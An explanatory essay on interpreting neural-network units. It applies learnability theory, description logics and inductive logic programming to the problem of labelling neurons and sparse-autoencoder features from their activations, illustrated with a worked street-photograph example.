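# What Learnability Theory Says About Inferring a Network's Concepts from Its Activations

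## Finding out which concept a unit responds to

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of small calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in those calculations automatically, and nobody writes down what any one part of the finished network is for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They often pick one part, record which inputs make it respond strongly, and name what those inputs have in common, such as "dog faces" or "crosswalk".

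The *unit* under study can be a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons), or a feature from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The unit produces a number, its *activation*, for each input. The *probing set* is the set of inputs on which the investigator records activations. A *concept* is a property that each input either has or lacks, so the theory can treat it as the set of inputs that have it. A *label* is the concept that somebody proposes to explain the unit, and the *concept language* is the set of all concepts that a given method can propose.

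A wrong label can do harm. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of its neurons is labeled "lung opacity" but responds to markings peculiar to one hospital. If most of the sick patients in the probing set came from that hospital, both concepts would match the recorded activations about equally well, and a doctor who relied on the label would be misled.

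### A unit and eight street photographs

The same problem appears in an example small enough to check by hand. The photographs and numbers are invented, but the labels resemble ones found in practice. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) reports the label "cross_walk" for one neuron of an image classifier and "road, car" for another.

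| Image | Objects in it | Activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk, road, car, building | 10.0 | positive |
| 2 | crosswalk, road, car, person | 9.2 | positive |
| 3 | crosswalk, road, car, traffic light | 8.8 | positive |
| 4 | crosswalk, road, car, tree | 8.1 | positive |
| 5 | road, bicycle, tree | 1.6 | negative |
| 6 | car, building | 0.9 | negative |
| 7 | person, building, tree | 0.3 | negative |
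| 8 | none (thick fog) | 0.0 | negative |

*Positive examples* are inputs that count as activating the unit, and *negative examples* are inputs that count as not activating it. The gap between 8.1 and 1.6 makes them easy to separate here. A concept *fits* if it is true of every positive example and no negative example. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (Funk, Jung and Voellmer, 2025) uses this definition for logical formulas in general.

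"Contains a crosswalk" fits. So does "contains a road and a car", because image 5 has a road without a car and image 6 has a car without a road. Suppose the only available concepts are lists of objects that an image must contain. With eight kinds of object there are 2⁸ = 256 such lists, counting the empty one. The four positive images share a crosswalk, a road and a car and nothing else, so a fitting list can draw only on those three. "Road" alone, "car" alone and the empty list each let in a negative image. That leaves five concepts that fit:

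- crosswalk
- crosswalk and road
- crosswalk and car
- road and car
- crosswalk, road and car

The eight photographs give no reason to choose one of the five concepts over another, although the concepts differ on other pictures. A picture of an empty crosswalk at dawn fits the first two concepts, and a picture of a motorway in traffic fits only "road and car".

### Labelling as learning in reverse

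Learning theorists were studying this problem long before anyone looked inside large networks. A learner is given some inputs, each labeled as inside or outside an unknown set, and must identify that set from a collection of candidates. Here the investigator is the learner, and the unit's response to each input provides the label.

Yan and colleagues put the connection in a useful form in December 2025: labelling a unit is roughly the inverse of training one. In training, engineers hold the human labels fixed and search for a network whose outputs agree with them. In labelling, investigators hold the network fixed and search for a human concept that agrees with the unit's output. The two searches have the same shape:

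- Training: find the network h in H that minimises L(h; D), where H is the set of possible networks, D the training data and L the loss, a measure of disagreement with the labels.
- Labelling: find the concept c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D), where f is the unit, C the concept language, D the probing set and sim a measure of agreement, such as the share of inputs on which unit and concept match.

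Because a probing set is like training data, results about training data also apply to probing sets. A label can match the probing set and fail elsewhere for the same reasons that a model can do well on its training data and badly on new data.

The inverse is only rough, though, and there is an important difference. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the standard theory, in which the learner knows in advance that the target belongs to a particular class of concepts. We have no such guarantee for a unit. Training shaped it to help reduce a loss, and the set of inputs on which it fires may not correspond to any English phrase or any formula of reasonable length.

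### Writing concepts down

A concept language that only lists objects cannot express "a road but no bicycle", or distinguish a person riding a bicycle from a person and a bicycle in the same picture. *Description logics* are a family of formal languages designed to express such concepts. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) introduces the vocabulary of these logics, which consists of names for individual things, names for classes, such as Car, and names for relations between pairs of things, such as "contains". A few symbols combine simple concepts into complex ones.

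| Notation | Reading | Example | Images it holds of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃r.C | related by r to some C | ∃contains.Crosswalk | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C ⊓ D | C and D | ∃contains.Road ⊓ ∃contains.Car | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C ⊔ D | C or D | ∃contains.Crosswalk ⊔ ∃contains.Bicycle | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| ¬C | not C | ¬∃contains.Building | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 |
| ∀r.C | related by r only to C | ∀contains.(Car ⊔ Building) | 6, 8 |

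It is easy to miss that the expression in the last row also covers image 8. That image contains nothing, so everything it contains is a car or a building. Krötzsch and colleagues warn of the same mistake with "all of whose children are female", which also covers people with no children. Expressions can also nest, as in ∃contains.(Person ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle), which describes an image containing a person who rides a bicycle.

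Ozaki (2021) points out in *Learning Description Logic Ontologies* that "concept" often means a set of examples in machine learning, while in description logic it means an expression like those in the table. Here a concept is the set, and an expression is a way of writing it down, so two expressions that hold of exactly the same inputs count as one concept.

An *ontology* adds background knowledge in the form of general statements, such as "every crosswalk is a road marking", written Crosswalk ⊑ RoadMarking. Since image 1 contains a crosswalk, a reasoning program can infer that it contains a road marking, although none is listed. This gives the street example another fitting concept, ∃contains.RoadMarking. Ontologies also treat unstated facts as unknown rather than false. If the list for image 1 omits bicycles, the program can prove that the image has none only once someone adds that the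 list is complete. The street example assumes that all its lists are complete.

Two description logics matter most in what follows. *EL* allows "and", "some", class names and a symbol ⊤ for "everything". *ALC* adds "or", "not" and "all". Standard reasoning tasks in EL take time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the known algorithms for ALC can take exponential time in the worst case. The five object lists from the street example are all EL concepts. ALC allows other candidate labels, including ∃contains.Road ⊓ ¬∃contains.Bicycle, "a road and no bicycle", which fits all eight images as well as "crosswalk" does. *On the Power and Limitations of Examples for Description Logic Concepts* (ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki, 2024) gives an example with three vehicles, one positive and two negative. The only EL concept that fits is "a bicycle that contains a battery", but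 in ALC "a bicycle that contains no basket" also fits.

Much of the work on searching for such concepts descends from *inductive logic programming*, or ILP, which learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. An ILP system looks for a rule that, added to the background knowledge, makes every positive example provable and no negative example provable. In Ozaki's example, the background knowledge says that John is a person and an expert on allergy, that allergy is a medical domain, and that every medical domain is a domain. John is a positive example of a domain expert and allergy is a negative one. The rules "whoever is an expert on some domain is a domain expert" and "every person is a domain expert" both meet these conditions, so logic alone is not enough to choose between them. ILP researchers commonly settle such ties by preferring the simplest rule, but if simplicity is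 measured by length, that would select the less sensible rule here, "every person is a domain expert".

### Three standards of success

What should count as finding the right label? Suppose the street unit fires exactly when an image contains a road and a car, but the investigator has proposed "crosswalk".

The investigator has failed by the standard of *exact identification*. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defines this as giving the learner one guess, which must be the target set itself. The label therefore fails if it disagrees with the unit on even one possible image, however rare, and the motorway in traffic is such an image. Servedio remarks that a learner might have to see every possible input to rule out very rare exceptions.

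*PAC learning* relaxes the demand. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that Ozaki credits to Angluin. Inputs arrive at random from some source, which mathematicians describe by a probability distribution D. The error of a label h for a unit f is the chance that they disagree on a fresh input from the same source:

error(h, f) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

A method meets the standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a label whose error is at most ε. The ε allows for rare exceptions, and the δ allows for an unlucky draw, such as eight photographs that all come from one city centre. The number of inputs needed depends on ε, δ and the concept language.

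Suppose a unit fires exactly when an image shows both a road and a car, but an investigator labels it "crosswalk". If 3% of images in the investigator's source show a road and a car without a crosswalk, and 1% show a crosswalk without both a road and a car, the label has an error of 4%. It passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.01. On a collection of motorway pictures, the same label for the same unit would be wrong on nearly every image, because a PAC guarantee applies only to the source of inputs it was established for. Even on that source, the guarantee can be uninformative if the unit rarely fires. When a unit fires on only 4% of inputs, a label that never holds of anything also has an error of 4%, so ε has to be small compared with how often the unit fires.

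*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows that this model differs from the one in Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), to which it is usually traced. Valiant's learner received only positive examples, could check whether any input it chose belonged to the target (a *membership query*), and had to return a concept with no false positives, though it could miss a small share of the positives. Under those rules, "crosswalk" fails for the street unit because it wrongly includes some images with no car. "Crosswalk, road and car" has no false positives, and would pass if nearly all the images that activate the unit contained a crosswalk. Researchers who look only at a unit's strongest inputs also work with positive examples alone, but usually without the membership queries or the ban on false positives.

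*Best approximation* is the standard for cases where no concept in the language matches the unit. If image 4 in the table had an activation of 1.0 instead, it would become a negative example. It would still contain a crosswalk, a road and a car, which is everything the three remaining positive images share, so no list of required objects could separate them from it. Any list could classify at most seven of the eight images correctly, and the same five concepts would tie for that score. In ALC, "a crosswalk and no tree" would classify all eight correctly, but perhaps only because image 4 happens to contain a tree.

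Success here means coming close to the best concept in the language. Yan and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. With high probability, the selected label's true agreement with the unit is within a margin of the best available agreement, and that margin shrinks as the probing set grows. This is the most realistic of the standards, given how little anyone can promise about units, but it is also the easiest to over-interpret. The best label in a language can still be a bad one, so a report that a method found the top-scoring concept means little without the score.

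### Two routes in practice

*Concept induction* uses logic to find a label. As Dalal and colleagues describe it, the method takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and an ontology that covers them all. It returns a description-logic expression that provably holds of every positive example and does not provably hold of any negative one. If no such expression exists, it returns approximations with accuracy scores. In practice the result is often an approximation, as it was for the "cross_walk" neuron. That neuron's label had a coverage of 0.994, meaning that it sorted 99.4% of the positive and negative examples correctly. Some of the images that activated the neuron appeared to have no crosswalk.

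*Automatic interpretation* uses a language model to describe what a unit responds to. Yan and colleagues list summarization by language models among the current ways of naming neurons, alongside curated datasets and models that relate images to text. Typically the model receives inputs that strongly activated the unit and writes a short explanation. A model then often scores the explanation, for instance by using it to predict which other inputs will activate the unit. For the street unit, the explanation might be "busy pedestrian crossings in a city". The concept language is now ordinary prose, which can express far more than a list of objects, but nobody has fixed which images count as "busy". Until a person or model judges each image, the explanation does not specify a definite set of inputs, so whether it fits has no definite answer.

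### Whether the network uses the concept

Both routes and all three standards compare a label with activations. The quantity sim(f, c; D) depends on the unit, the concept and the probing set, but not on what the network does with the unit's value afterwards.

If we set to zero every connection that carries the street unit's value onward, its activations on the eight photographs stay the same and "crosswalk" fits as well as before, but the unit no longer affects the network's output. So even a label that is right about every possible image is no evidence that the network relies on crosswalks when it classifies a street. Evidence for that has to come from changing the unit's activation and measuring the effect on the output.

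## Turning activations into positive and negative examples

The eight street photographs came already sorted, and the gap between activations of 8.1 and 1.6 made the sorting look obvious. Many units leave no such gap, so the investigator has to decide what counts as activating. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on an input x. A sorting rule has an upper cut-off t₊ and a lower cut-off t₋:

- x is a positive example if a(x) ≥ t₊.
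- x is a negative example if a(x) ≤ t₋.
- x drops out if a(x) lies between the two.

The search for a label starts from these examples and usually doesn't use the original activation values, so changing the two cut-offs can change the label.

### Common cut-off rules

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, recorded the activations of 64 neurons in a scene classifier on 1,370 photographs. For each neuron, they counted a photograph as positive if it reached at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation and negative if it reached at most 20%. They discarded the photographs in between, and they call the 80% figure "somewhat arbitrary". For the street unit, whose maximum is 10.0, the cut-offs are 8.0 and 2.0, which give exactly the sorting in the table.

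The maximum activation comes from a single input, so one new photograph can move both cut-offs. Suppose a ninth street photograph produces an activation of 13.0. The cut-offs rise to 10.4 and 2.6, and the new photograph becomes the only positive example. The four crosswalk photographs fall into the discarded middle, even though their activations have not changed.

Another kind of rule counts a fixed share of inputs as positive, such as the top 5%. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that Network Dissection, an early labelling method, aimed to explain the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations at individual locations within images. A single extreme value has little effect on this kind of rule, but every unit gets the same proportion of positives. If a unit responds to one input in ten thousand, nearly all of its top 5% are inputs it barely responds to.

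Automatic interpretation often uses only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, with no negative examples. MILAN, a method that trains a small network to describe images, uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most. Sampling from every quantile adds weaker responses. When the research group EleutherAI scores explanations of sparse-autoencoder features, it draws five activating excerpts from deciles (tenths) of the activation distribution, plus twenty random excerpts that do not activate the feature. The scoring model then gives a yes or no for each excerpt, so a weak response counts the same as a strong one.

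On the street photographs, these choices lead to different answers. The concept language is again the 256 lists of required objects.

| Rule | Positive images | Negative images | Lists that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the maximum, at most 20% | 1–4 | 5–8 | the five found earlier, including "crosswalk" and "road and car" |
| Top 5%, rounded up to one image | 1 | 2–8 | six, all requiring a building, such as "road and building" |
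| At least 10% of the maximum, the rest negative | 1–5 | 6–8 | "road" |
| Any activation above zero, the rest negative | 1–7 | 8 | none |
| Four strongest images, no negatives | 1–4 | none | eight, including the empty list |

If we lower the upper cut-off from 80% to 10% of the maximum, only image 5, the road with a bicycle, changes from a negative to a positive example. The five concepts that fit before no longer do, and the only one that now fits is "road", which did not fit before. Both answers are valid, but the first describes what makes the unit respond strongly and the second what makes it respond more than slightly, so a label means little without its cut-offs.

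Discarding the middle has a real advantage, since inputs near a single cut-off are the ones most likely to land on the wrong side by accident. The price is that the accuracy figure covers only the extremes. Suppose a quarter of all inputs fall in the middle and a label is wrong on 2% of the others. If someone later picks a single cut-off, so that every input gets a yes or a no, the label's total error is

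0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × (error in the middle),

which could be anything from 1.5% to 26.5%.

### Learning from positive examples alone

The last row of the table shows that without negatives, even the empty list, which is true of every image, fits the four strongest photographs. More positives would not help, because every example of the right concept also fits a concept that is too broad.

E. Mark Gold worked out the extent of this problem in 1967, partly to understand how children could learn a language from the sentences they hear. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys his model and later work based on it. In the model, a learner receives members of an unknown set one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses what the set is. It succeeds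 if from some point on it always gives the same correct answer, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point. This is a very generous standard, with no limit on the number of examples.

Gold proved that, even so, no learner can succeed on every set in a class that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set. To see why, suppose some learner could, and let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be the members of an infinite set L in the class.

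1. Show the learner x₁ over and over. This is a complete presentation of the set {x₁}, so the learner must at some point name {x₁}.
2. Then show it x₂ over and over. The target could now be {x₁, x₂}, so the learner must at some point name that set.
3. Continue with x₃, x₄ and so on.

The resulting sequence includes every member of L, so it is a complete presentation of L. But the learner changes its answer infinitely often on this sequence, so it never settles on L, which contradicts the assumption.

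In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition that determines whether a class of concepts is learnable. A *telltale* for a concept L is a finite set T of its members such that no other concept L′ in the class satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊂ L. In other words, no concept narrower than L contains all of T. Any learner that succeeds on L must reach a point after which it keeps answering L for as long as it sees only members of L. Let T be the set of examples up to that point. If a narrower concept L′ contained T, the learner could see the same examples when the target was L′. Every later example would also belong to L, so the learner would keep answering L and never identify L′. Every concept in a learnable class therefore has a telltale. Conversely, if a program can list the telltales, a learner can succeed by checking the concepts in a fixed order. At each step, it names the first concept that contains all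 the examples so far and whose telltale members listed so far have all appeared among them.

When a concept is a list of required objects, a telltale for it is a set of images whose only shared objects are the ones listed. Images 1 to 4 are a telltale for "crosswalk, road and car" but not for "road and car", because all four also contain a crosswalk. If a picture of a motorway in traffic, which has no crosswalk, also activated the unit, adding it to the four would give a telltale for "road and car".

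Gold's theorem is no obstacle to learning this language, because it has only 256 concepts. The theorem does apply to descriptions in English, which can specify any finite collection of excerpts by listing them and can also specify an unlimited set, such as "sentences about roads". So no method that reads only activating excerpts is guaranteed to find the right description for every unit, however many excerpts it reads. In practice people reject "one of these fifteen sentences" as an explanation because they prefer short general descriptions, even though it fits the excerpts perfectly.

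An investigator who looks only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly gets less information than Gold's learner, who eventually sees every member of the set. Inputs that activate the unit weakly never reach the top of the ranking, so if a telltale includes one of them, the investigator never sees the whole telltale.

#### The narrowest fit

One response is to choose the narrowest concept that fits, which Lange and colleagues call the subset principle. For lists of required objects, this means requiring every object that the positive images share, here "crosswalk, road and car". If the unit does respond to some list of objects, everything on that list must appear in all the positive images, so the guess never includes an image that it should leave out. The guess can only err by being too narrow, and further positives can correct that, as the motorway picture would by removing the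 crosswalk from the list.

However, a fixed set of photographs may not contain the needed correction. The policy also depends on the concept language. If the language includes "or", the narrowest concept covering four images can be a description of just those four, which fits them perfectly but doesn't generalize to new ones. Lange and colleagues also report a class of sets that a learner can identify from positive examples, but only if it sometimes guesses too broadly.

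#### Near misses

Negative examples remove Gold's difficulty. For a class made up of all finite sets and one infinite set L, the learner can answer L until it sees a member of L marked as negative. After that, it can answer with the set of positive examples seen so far.

In a small sample, the result depends heavily on which negatives the investigator has. Image 8, which shows fog, and image 7, which shows a person, a building and a tree, exclude only the empty list. Image 5 also excludes "road" and image 6 also excludes "car", because each shares that feature with the positive images. The most useful negatives are *near misses*, which have almost everything the positives have. If an empty crosswalk on a road failed to activate the unit, it would eliminate both "crosswalk" and "crosswalk and road".

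Random sampling seldom finds near misses for a rare concept. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions a crosswalk, the chance that any of twenty random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Twenty random negatives can therefore easily fail to rule out a label that is far too broad. The investigator has to search for near misses or make them.

### What the strongest inputs leave out

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly show only part of what it does, but this would matter little if they accounted for nearly all of its effect. Oikarinen and Weng tested whether they do in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each validation image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of the changes, whether helpful or harmful.

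| Images, from the strongest activation down | Share of the neuron's effect, average over all layers | Share in the last block of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The top 15 images each have roughly nine times the effect of an average image, so it makes sense to study them, but there are too few to account for much of the neuron's total effect. A label based on the 15 images that MILAN uses describes the inputs behind about a quarter of one percent of that total.

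That would still be harmless if weaker activations came from the same kinds of input as strong ones. This is roughly true of some neurons. Neuron 140 in the last block, for example, responds to birds throughout its range, although the kind of bird varies with the strength of the activation. But neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An investigator who starts with the highest activations will see snow and may well stop before reaching the dog-like animals.

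Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to the whole range of activations. They scored each explanation by using it to predict activations on new images and measuring the correlation with the real ones. On ResNet-50, their method averaged 0.38, compared with 0.19 for a method that uses the top 100 images and 0.09 for MILAN. Part of this gain comes from using several concepts per neuron, since the method scores 0.24 with only one.

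These scores came from a model that judged whether each concept was present. Studies with human raters had the same flaw as the labelling methods, because they usually showed raters a neuron's top images and asked whether the description matched. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers, and only for the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. "An outdoor scene" would get a perfect score for the street unit, because raters aren't asked about outdoor scenes that don't activate it.

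*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the final version of that work, reports a study that avoids this. The researchers took 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, and explained each neuron with five methods, giving 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. For each pair, three raters judged whether the concept was present in each of 180 images drawn from the whole range of activations. The score was the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation.

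The best scores were correlations of only about 0.2, which means that the presence of the concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation. Part of the shortfall arises because raters make mistakes and a yes-or-no concept can't match every difference in activation strength. But these problems affected all five methods, and the best results came from the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two methods that use language models to write explanations did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute partly to overly specific descriptions of the strongest inputs. The best-scoring method may have had an advantage because it relies on SigLIP, a model that matches text to images, and the study also used SigLIP to choose images and to help interpret the ratings.

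### The source of the examples

Selecting examples by activation changes their distribution, and therefore which inputs a PAC guarantee covers. If an investigator keeps only the photographs with the highest and lowest activations, those examples come from a different distribution than a random sample of the same photographs would.

Sometimes it is possible to undo the selection. *Beyond Top Activations* relies on this, because having raters judge a concept on all 50,000 images of a probing set would cost about $600 for a single pair. The researchers instead drew images in proportion to how much each was likely to contribute to the correlation, and then corrected for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing image x under plain random sampling and q(x) the probability under the selective scheme. For any quantity h,

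average of h under p = average of (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x) under q.

An image that the scheme picks ten times too often therefore counts one tenth as much. The formula fails if the scheme can never pick some image that matters, because weighting cannot make up for an image that is never sampled. To prevent this, the researchers drew a fifth of their sample uniformly at random. A list of top activations gives every other input zero probability of being picked, so weighting cannot correct its bias.

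Similar reasoning applies when a label moves from one collection of inputs to another. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in the new collection as in the old one, the label's error can grow at most w-fold. If the new collection contains something the old one lacked, this limit no longer applies and the label could fail completely. Dalal and colleagues saw a mild case of this with their "cross_walk" neuron. They recorded its activations on photographs and later tested it on crosswalk pictures from the web. Most of the pictures that failed to activate it were computer-generated.

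The choice of probing set can also change the label itself. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of possible English that common collections cover.

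Even a small decision about what to record, such as whether to include the first position of each text, can matter. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models in which a few positions in a text produce very large activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in activations, but only 3% when they left out the first position of each text. They also found 62 sparse-autoencoder features in this model that fired almost exclusively at the first position, so an investigator who skips that position would find almost no positive examples for them. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance after they left out the first position.

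### Errors and gaps in the annotations

So far, only the sorting of the inputs has been in doubt, but their descriptions can also be wrong. If an annotator overlooks the crosswalk in image 4, the positive images appear to share only a road and a car. "Road and car" is then the only list that fits, whereas the correct annotations left five candidates. The photographs seem to determine the list when they don't, and nothing in the result reveals the error.

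Concept induction scores a label by what a program can prove from the images' annotations, so missing annotations can make the score too low or too high. If a positive image contains a crosswalk that nobody recorded, the program cannot prove that it is there, and the label "crosswalk" wrongly loses a point. The same omission in a negative image wrongly adds a point, because the program counts the image as having no crosswalk.

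Mapping annotations to the ontology can also leave gaps. Dalal and colleagues linked each annotated object to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia, and required the names to match exactly. An object annotated as "zebra crossing" would therefore not be linked to a class called "crosswalk". They also used only the list of objects in each image, not the more detailed annotations that mark where each object is.

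Asking people to judge the images again introduces new errors, and for rare concepts the wrong marks can outnumber the correct ones. Raters in *Beyond Top Activations* were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 500 of 50,000 images. One rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 385 of them but wrongly mark about 11,385 of the rest, so only 3% of the marks would be right. If we count an image only when three raters all mark it, and their mistakes are independent, about 228 correct images remain alongside 602 wrong ones. *Beyond Top Activations* therefore started from SigLIP's estimate of how likely the concept was to be present in each image and used Bayes' rule to update it with the ratings, so a few mistaken marks could not easily turn an unlikely image into a positive example.

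## Choosing the language in which concepts may be stated

Even with sensible cut-offs and correct annotations, five different labels fit the street photographs. There were no more than five because the investigator considered only lists of required objects. A richer concept language would have included many more that fit, and one that allowed every concept would have made learning impossible.

### Why some restriction is unavoidable

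In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without bias cannot generalize. He defined *bias* as any reason for choosing one concept over another, other than how well they fit the examples. *Language bias* is bias that comes from the choice of concept language.

Counting the possible concepts shows why Mitchell was right. Suppose annotators record only whether each image contains a crosswalk, a road, a car and a tree. That gives 2⁴ = 16 kinds of image. A concept either includes or leaves out each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. If the investigator records the unit's response to ten of the kinds, each response eliminates half of the remaining concepts, so 2⁶ = 64 still fit.

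Suppose "road, car and tree" is one of the six untried kinds. Of the 64 concepts that fit the ten examples, 32 include it and 32 leave it out, because each concept that includes it can be matched with another that differs from it only on that kind. The same is true of the other five untried kinds, so the ten examples give no information about any of the six.

The result is very different if we allow only lists of required objects. With four objects, there are just 16 such lists. Suppose an image with only a road and a car activates the unit, while "crosswalk, road and tree" and "crosswalk, car and tree" do not. The positive example rules out every list that requires a crosswalk or a tree, and the negative examples rule out "road", "car" and the empty list. That leaves "road and car", which predicts the unit's response to every kind of image.

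That prediction comes partly from the language. If the unit fires on roads with cars but no trees, the three examples would still look the same, but the prediction for "road, car and tree" would be wrong. Restricting the language makes it possible to learn from a few examples, but it can also make the learner confident in a wrong prediction.

### From word lists to free prose

The languages that researchers use for labelling units run roughly from poor to rich.

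| Concept language | A label it allows | A concept it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "crosswalk" | a road and a car |
| Class hierarchy, one class at a time | "road marking" | a road and no bicycle |
| Logical combinations of annotations | "road and not bicycle" | a person riding a bicycle |
| Relational description logic | "a person who rides a bicycle" | a car whose driver is also its owner |
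| Free prose | "a street that looks dangerous to cross" | hard to name one, but the boundary is vague |

Network Dissection chooses each label from a fixed set of annotated concepts. CLIP-Dissect, which relies on a model that matches images to text, can use a list of common English words instead. Dalal and colleagues object that such a list is too coarse for specialized fields such as gene studies or medical diagnosis, and that it leaves out how the words are related.

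A class hierarchy supplies some of those relations, so a label can be as general as "road marking" or as specific as "crosswalk". Dalal and colleagues used two million Wikipedia classes, but these give fewer than two million distinct concepts. The images connect to the hierarchy only through the annotated objects, so two classes that cover the same objects count as one concept. A bigger hierarchy can therefore provide better names, but it can't add distinctions that are missing from the annotations.

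Logical combinations join concepts with connectives, which in this line of work are usually AND, OR and AND NOT, according to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025). None of these can produce a true statement from two false ones, so a formula built from them is false wherever all its concepts are absent. A unit that fires on featureless images, such as image 8 (fog with no objects in it), therefore has no accurate label in this language.

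Relational description logics can also describe relations between objects. In *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics*, Funk, Jung and Voellmer (2026) study ALCQI(f), which extends ALC with counting, numerical comparisons and relations read backwards. Their example covers any male elephant that has two or more daughters or a weight of three tons or more. The same logic could express "at least two cars" for street photographs, but someone has to record the relations and numbers first. Dalal and colleagues left out such details partly because DL-Learner, a program that can handle them, did not scale to their two million classes.

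Prose can describe things that no annotator recorded. It still has a language bias, because a language model tends to write some kinds of description and not others. But nobody can list the concepts the model might generate, so it is hard to apply any theorem that assumes a known set of candidates.

### What restrictions make possible

In *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, Haussler (1986) showed that the strength of a language bias can be measured in a way that relates directly to learning performance. One such measure is the number of ways a language's concepts can divide m inputs into positives and negatives. With no restriction the number is 2ᵐ, and a smaller number means fewer examples are enough. But a learner also has to find a concept that fits the examples, which can be difficult even in a language that needs few of them.

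#### Scenes with several objects

The difficulty appears as soon as an image contains two objects. An image of a red parked car next to a blue moving bicycle contains something red and something moving, but nothing that is both. If the label is "something red and moving", the learner must track which object has which property.

*Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (Haussler, 1989) analyzes this problem for concepts of the form "there are distinct objects x₁, …, xᵣ such that f₁ and f₂ and … and fₛ", where each f restricts a property of one object or a relation between two. An arch, for example, consists of two posts that stand apart and support a lintel.

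Haussler proved that deciding whether any such concept fits a set of examples is *NP-complete*. A polynomial-time method for this problem would give polynomial-time methods for many other problems for which none is known. The result holds even if every scene has exactly two objects, all properties are yes-or-no, and there are no relations.

His proof turns logic puzzles into scenes, and a small version shows how. Take 40 properties, arranged in 20 pairs.

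1. For each pair, make a positive scene in which one object lacks only one property of the pair and the other object lacks only its partner. No object has both properties, so a fitting concept cannot require both of the same object.
2. For each pair, make a negative scene in which both objects lack both properties of the pair and have all the others. A fitting concept must require at least one of the two, or it would include this scene.
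3. Add a positive scene in which both objects have every property, and another in which one object has every property and the other has none. These force the concept to describe a single object and to require only the presence of properties.

A fitting concept must therefore require exactly one property from each pair. These 42 examples leave 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 concepts that fit, and none of them is broader than another. Any choice from each pair works here, but other negative scenes can impose arbitrary conditions on the choices, and finding a fitting concept then means finding choices that satisfy all of them.

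Therefore, no polynomial-time method can PAC-learn these concepts from random examples alone and state its answer in the same language, unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms can solve using coin flips, and most researchers expect it to be smaller than NP. The obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of examples, since Haussler showed that any concept in the language that fits a reasonably large random sample is probably accurate, however the learner found it.

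He also showed that the difficulty disappears if the number of objects per scene has a fixed limit and the learner can ask *subset queries*, which ask whether every scene that satisfies a given description belongs to the target. But answering such a query for a unit means checking every possible image that matches the description, and each run of the network checks only one.

#### Determinate rules

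Researchers in inductive logic programming looked for rules that avoid this ambiguity. A rule is *determinate* if each new thing in it is fixed once the earlier ones are known. A determinate rule can refer to "the largest object in the image" but not to "an object in the image", because there can be several.

Džeroski, Muggleton and Russell proved in 1992 that a learner can find, in polynomial time, definitions made of at most k determinate rules. The rules must not be recursive or contain function symbols, and their depth, the number of steps from the input to anything they mention, must have a fixed limit. The result holds for input distributions that are "simple" in a technical sense. The proof turns each statement in a rule into a yes-or-no property of the whole input, such as "the largest object is red". A determinate rule then becomes a list of required properties, much like the street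 lists.

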